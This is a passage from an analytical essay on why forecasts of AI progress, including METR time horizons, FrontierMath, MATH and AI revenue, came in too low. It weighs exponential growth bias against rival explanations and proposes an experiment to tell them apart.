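The third objection, that some of the tasks may be impossible, could matter more than it seems. Suppose 15 percent of the tasks that staff give to AI can't be done, for example because a file is missing. To succeed on 80 percent overall, a model has to succeed on 94 percent of the rest. On METR's curve, this shortens the 80 percent horizon by the same factor that separates the 50 and 80 percent horizons, which was about 5.5 for GPT-5, so a 33-fold gap would shrink to sixfold. If 20 percent of the tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80 percent horizon of any length.

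Judging by OpenAI's own November report, an 80 percent success rate is an especially harsh standard for real work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50 percent horizon was therefore probably around two hours, although their 80 percent horizon was only about 12 minutes. Success falls more slowly with task length than it does on METR's tasks, as would happen if many failures had little to do with length.

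The gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether it is growing. A constant gap only causes a delay. If real-work horizons double every 131 days, as METR's have since 2023, a 33-fold gap is a delay of under two years and a 133-fold gap is a delay of about two and a half. A forecaster who ignored the gap would predict the direction and speed of progress correctly but give too early a date.

Naam thinks the gap is widening. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. But the success rate on OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours doubled, from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. If success falls with task length along METR's curve, as steeply as GPT-5's two horizons imply, that is equivalent to the horizon growing 3.6-fold in seven months, or doubling about every four months. Both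 findings can be right if AI is quickly learning to do longer tasks but remains unreliable on short ones.

Progress on work that depends on judgement is even harder to plot as a trend line. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems for its November update, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

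## Forecasters' own reasoning and the causes of their errors

Some forecasters have written down how they arrived at their numbers. One of them, Todd, clearly admits to exponential growth bias, but his admission doesn't match his best-documented forecast. More often, forecasters compounded from too low a rate, expected progress to slow, or never looked at a trend. But few people explain their forecasts, and those who do can be wrong about their own reasoning.

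### Who explains a forecast

*The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* argues that forecasters' reasons are often more valuable than their numbers, and that traditional forecasting loses most of this value. The essay promotes a forecasting system built around recorded reasons, but its complaint applies to AI forecasts. Only 33 of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey for 2025 explained their revenue forecasts, and 22 of those explanations were vague, such as "extrapolate previous trends".

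The forecasters most likely to have the bias may also explain their forecasts the least. Epoch AI read the explanations for forecasts on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research. People who forecast scores of 1.2 or more argued that companies would work hard on such tasks and that the tasks give quick feedback. Those who forecast scores below 0.9 wrote things like "this was a naive guess". Exponential growth bias could have produced some of those low forecasts, but the explanations don't show whether it did.

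The standing expert panel has left a much fuller record, with over 460,000 words from experts about their reasons in the first three surveys, according to Murphy and colleagues. In the fourth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that panelists could agree on the direction of AI's effects but disagree deeply about why. Some thought that high company valuations and the rapid construction of data centres were a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without more staff. A panel's median forecast may therefore have no single cause.

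### Todd's admission

Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20, rather than from 10 to 12. Someone who makes this mistake forecasts a gain of the same number of points in each period, as a person with exponential growth bias would.

His new rule works only near the bottom of a benchmark's S-curve, and on some tests it doesn't work even there. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that random guessing already scores about 25 percent on a test with four answer options, such as MMLU.

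The rule applies better to FrontierMath, where guessing hardly helps. After joining the expert panel in August 2025, Todd forecast a best score of 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The survey listed a best score of 19 percent from April 2025, and AI passed 32 percent before the end of that year. Had the best score kept rising at its average pace in points since mid-2024, it would have reached about 55 percent by the end of 2026. The mistake Todd describes would therefore have made his forecast for that date more accurate.

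Todd's forecast isn't linear either, since it rises by about 8 points a year until the end of 2026 and by about 16 points a year after that. He calls his panel forecasts rushed, so he may not have based them on any trend. His admission may better fit his informal projections from March 2025. He counts about three of those as on track and three or four as too slow.

Todd says he had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. But by then he had also stopped splitting the difference between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one, so either change could explain the improvement.

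### Forecasts without a trend

Forecasts for Cybench, the benchmark of hacking tasks, may also show the bias. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend and said only that the tasks looked hard. Epoch AI couldn't tell how they had turned that judgment into a number.

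These respondents don't seem to have projected any growth that they could misjudge, although their forecasts were too low, which fits the popular idea that people don't take exponentials seriously. If they had thought the tasks were easy, the same reasoning could equally have produced a forecast that was too high.

Other Cybench forecasters wrongly expected AI companies to be reluctant to report high scores, because a high score would suggest dangerous hacking skills and bring unwelcome scrutiny. A forecaster who believed this might expect rapid progress and still predict a low published score.

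A similar problem affected a question about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high". The median respondent gave this a 30 percent chance, and OpenAI did raise it. Many argued that AI would struggle to devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition also allowed a "high" rating if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents didn't expect that. Their mistake about what AI could do for novices has little to do with compounding.

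### Compounding at the wrong rate

Forecasters who misjudge a growth rate should give explanations that multiply by the wrong number. The revenue forecasts fit this pattern well. Many respondents expected revenue to grow "2-3× per year", but it grew 4.8-fold. Cotra made the same error with a somewhat higher multiple. In December 2024 she forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion a year later, 3.8 times what she remembered as the survey's starting figure. The actual figure was about $30.5 billion.

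The time-horizon forecasters also thought in doublings. Cotra extended METR's trend and added a little in case growth had sped up, but the forecast was still too low. Greenblatt's forecast in 2025 had been too high, because he found it plausible that companies would train models far more heavily on checkable problems and that this would make progress very fast. Companies did scale up that training, but Greenblatt noted in August that it hadn't produced very large jumps. His error was about what causes progress, and errors of that kind can make a forecast too high or too low.

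A forecast that splits the difference between two trends, as Todd's did, will be wrong if either trend holds. Greenblatt put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. Over a year, the slower trend multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and the faster one by 6.5. A forecast at the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 4.7, is 28 percent too low if the faster trend continues and 40 percent too high if growth returns to the slower one. After two years on the faster trend, the forecast is about half the true figure.

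This is a sensible way to forecast when both trends seem equally likely, but it can produce a long run of low forecasts because the same guess about the trend affects every question. Todd's misses may therefore all come from one unlucky guess.

Even a single group of forecasters has both overestimated and underestimated growth rates. By July 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that progress on quantitative measures was at about 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from its earlier estimate of 65 percent. In November, Lifland and colleagues called METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research "very unexpected". These forecasters routinely extend exponential trends, so exponential growth bias seems an unlikely cause of their errors.

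### Expecting progress to slow down

An expected slowdown is the simplest explanation for the expert panel's FrontierMath forecasts, which were below even a straight line.

Steinhardt wrote down this kind of reasoning in advance. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, he observed that huge early gains on older benchmarks often gave way to slower progress. He therefore expected progress on MATH to be only 60 percent as fast as before. For MMLU, which he thought was past its first burst of gains, he assumed 75 percent of the earlier pace. Without that slowdown, he would have forecast an MMLU score of 89 percent. The actual score was between 89 percent and his forecast, so some slowdown was realistic, but he assumed slightly too much.

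Disbelief can have the same effect. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that some AI forecasters gained an advantage simply by taking trends on logarithmic charts seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. One example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The earlier scenario predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023. According to Nardo, the scenario's technical forecasts mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

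If Nardo is right, forecasters who ignored these charts should have done worse. But a person can read a chart correctly and still doubt that the trend will continue. Anyone who doubted OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute was right to do so. Exponential growth bias would instead make people misjudge where the trend leads.

Forecasters may also accept a benchmark trend but doubt that the benchmark measures the right thing. Todd gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, for two reasons. He hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he thought finding new ideas might be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers. A perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would have corrected only the first.

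### Improvements that forecasters left out

Minerva's jump on MATH from about 7 to 50 percent is the clearest case of a change that forecasters could not have predicted by extending a trend. A forecaster who extended the relationship between model size and score would have missed most of the gain. According to Steinhardt, making the model 8.7 times larger added only about 7 points, while having it answer each question many times and choose the most common answer added almost 17. Google also trained it on more mathematics and had it write out its reasoning step by step.

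To forecast MATH for June 2023, Steinhardt and his research group listed possible improvements and guessed how many percentage points each would add. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he estimates how much each actually added.

| Source of improvement | Expected points | Estimated actual points |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to choose among many answers | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
| Training on more mathematics | About 5 | −1 |
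| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More training data in general | Not listed | 2 |

The last column adds up to 18 points, although the record rose by 19.3. The individual figures are rough guesses. He based the 8 points for step-by-step reasoning partly on a similar method's results on an easier benchmark. The zero in the first row is partly due to the rules. Researchers found a better way to choose among answers, worth about 10 points, but they had trained it on data the contest didn't allow.

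Steinhardt forgot that larger models usually come with more training data, which would have raised his forecast. He also forgot that a new model can be worse than the previous record holder in some respects, which would have lowered it. His final forecast was still close to the result, but he had also considered trends and other people's forecasts, so its accuracy wasn't due only to his list of considerations.

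Lists like this will probably make forecasts too low more often than too high, because people can't include methods that nobody has thought of yet. But the method involves no compounding, so exponential growth bias is unlikely to be the reason when a forecaster who uses it is badly wrong.

### Displayed scores and narrow ranges

Forecasting websites often show the current value next to the question, and people may stay too close to it. A participant in Steinhardt's contest, commenting on *AI forecasting two years in*, suspected that plotting current scores had lowered the forecasts of less informed participants. Staying close to the current value could make forecasts of a rising quantity too low, as exponential growth bias does. Unlike that bias, this effect depends on the number displayed, so a higher number should raise the forecast even if the growth rate stays the same.

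The AI Digest survey came close to testing this by accident. Its organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, once o3 had raised the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55 to about 72 percent. Some respondents who gave lower forecasts still reasoned from 55. However, the survey didn't randomly assign respondents to the old or new score, and those who answered later also knew more about o3.

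People don't always stay close to the number they see. The survey also asked what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. It gave recent averages of 0.38 and 0.45 percent, but the median forecast was 2 percent and the result was about 0.6 percent. Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a round number such as 1 or 2. On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above the theoretical maximum of 1.82, apparently without considering that there was a maximum.

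Narrow ranges are a separate problem. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave upper limits for AI's scores in 2024, which they thought AI had only a 5 percent chance of exceeding. A year later, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of AI exceeding the superforecasters' limits at 25 percent on MATH and 50 percent on MMLU. For the AI experts' limits, the chances were 15 percent on MATH and 30 percent on MMLU. Steinhardt's own limit on MATH had only a 7 percent chance of being exceeded. These later forecasts aren't results, but they suggest that most participants had been too sure of themselves.

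Steinhardt attributes the forecasts' narrow ranges to lack of practice. Ensthaler and colleagues found that people who add percentages instead of compounding them leave too little room for high outcomes, so exponential growth bias could also contribute. But benchmark scores can't exceed 100 percent, which leaves much less room for compounding to stretch the upper end of the range. A narrow range also can't by itself explain why the central forecast was too low.

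### Explanations after the event

Once forecasters know the result, they can easily find a plausible reason for their error that isn't the real one. Cotra gives an example in Planned Obsolescence. When she saw how low her revenue forecast for 2025 had been, her first explanation was that she had misread the question as asking for the year's total. She had misread it, and the total for 2025 was very close to her forecast of $17 billion.

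Then she realised that the misreading couldn't have caused her error, because she must have made her forecast by multiplying the survey's starting figure, which was already annualised, by the growth she expected. Her best guess was that the starting figure was too low. Applying her multiple to the corrected figure of $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion, still a fifth below the result.

Reasons written at the time of the forecast are more trustworthy, but they can also fail to match the number. In the same post, Cotra forecast combined revenue of $110 billion for the end of 2026 and described this as roughly a fivefold increase. Her starting figure was $30.5 billion, so $110 billion is a 3.6-fold increase, and a fivefold increase would have been about $152 billion. If revenue reaches that level, readers who see only her number will conclude that she expected too little growth, even though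 the rate in her explanation was about right.

Todd's admission may have a similar problem. He wrote it after AI had beaten most of his forecasts, when the difference between linear and exponential thinking was an obvious lesson. That lesson can be correct even if linear thinking didn't produce his earlier forecasts. People whose forecasts turned out well have little reason to look for a mistake, so they are unlikely to report linear reasoning that happened to work.

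### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured forecasters' exponential growth bias and compared it with their forecasts of AI progress. O'Neill and colleagues fit doubling times to several measures of AI and extend them to 2030, but they don't measure what anyone else expected. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane assert that people extrapolate AI progress in straight lines, and support this with quotations.

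A direct test would have two parts. In the first, forecasters would answer paid questions about how large an imaginary quantity would be in one, two, three and five years, given a stated growth rate such as tripling every year. Some would answer unaided and others would use their usual software. Each person's answers would give a score for their bias.

Then they would forecast a real measure of AI with no ceiling, such as METR's time horizon, for the same four periods. They would also write down the starting figure they used and the growth they expected in each year. The researchers could then divide each person's error into three factors:

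Q ÷ F = (Q₀ ÷ S) × (G ÷ g) × (S × g ÷ F)

Q is the outcome, F the forecast, Q₀ the true starting figure, and S the starting figure the forecaster used. G is the factor by which the quantity actually grew, and g is the factor that the forecaster's own yearly growth rates imply. The first bracket measures the error in the starting figure, and the second measures the error about growth, including any slowdown the forecaster expected. Only the third measures a failure to compound, and it is greater than 1 when forecasters underestimate what their own growth rates imply.

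The AI Digest revenue forecasts are a rough example. Actual revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast. If forecasters expected revenue to grow 2.5-fold a year for 16 months, the three factors are about 1.36, 1.40 and 1.00, so neglect of compounding explains none of the error. But threefold growth, the top of the quoted range, would raise the third factor to about 1.27. The growth rate and the median forecast may also come from different people, and only getting both from the same people could show whether neglect of compounding contributed.

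The experimenters should also vary at random how they present the data. Half the forecasters would see past values on an ordinary scale and half on a logarithmic one, and half would see a slightly outdated starting figure. The rival causes predict different results:

| Cause of low forecasts | Forecasters' stated growth | Forecast compared with stated growth | Effect of a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
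| Exponential growth bias | About right | Too low, especially at later dates | Raises distant forecasts most |
| Growth-rate error | Too low from the start | Matches | Small |
| Expected slowdown | Falls over time | Matches | Small |
| Staying close to the displayed figure | Any | Too low even one year ahead | Small |

Logarithmic charts can also push estimates up because people misread the axis, so forecasters should mark a point on the chart as well as give a number.

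A related method exists for series that fluctuate. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) generated artificial series from known formulas, asked language models for repeated forecasts, and calculated the persistence implied by their forecasts of each series. It drew on earlier experiments in which people's long-term forecasts were more biased than their short-term ones, and in which telling people more about how the series behaved made no difference. Researchers could do the same with artificial series that grow as fast as measures of AI do, and ask forecasters to estimate a growth rate that the researchers already know.

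The expert panel would suit this test. It already shows members past data, and its 339 experts would be enough to detect a correlation between bias and forecasts as small as about 0.15, by the usual statistical standard. Earlier panels were too small. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) followed researchers from 2016 to 2019 but had only 49 people for its question about human-level AI, too few to detect a correlation much below 0.4.

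The researchers also wouldn't have to wait years for an answer, because the third factor can be calculated from what forecasters say when they give their forecasts. Only the second factor depends on the outcome.
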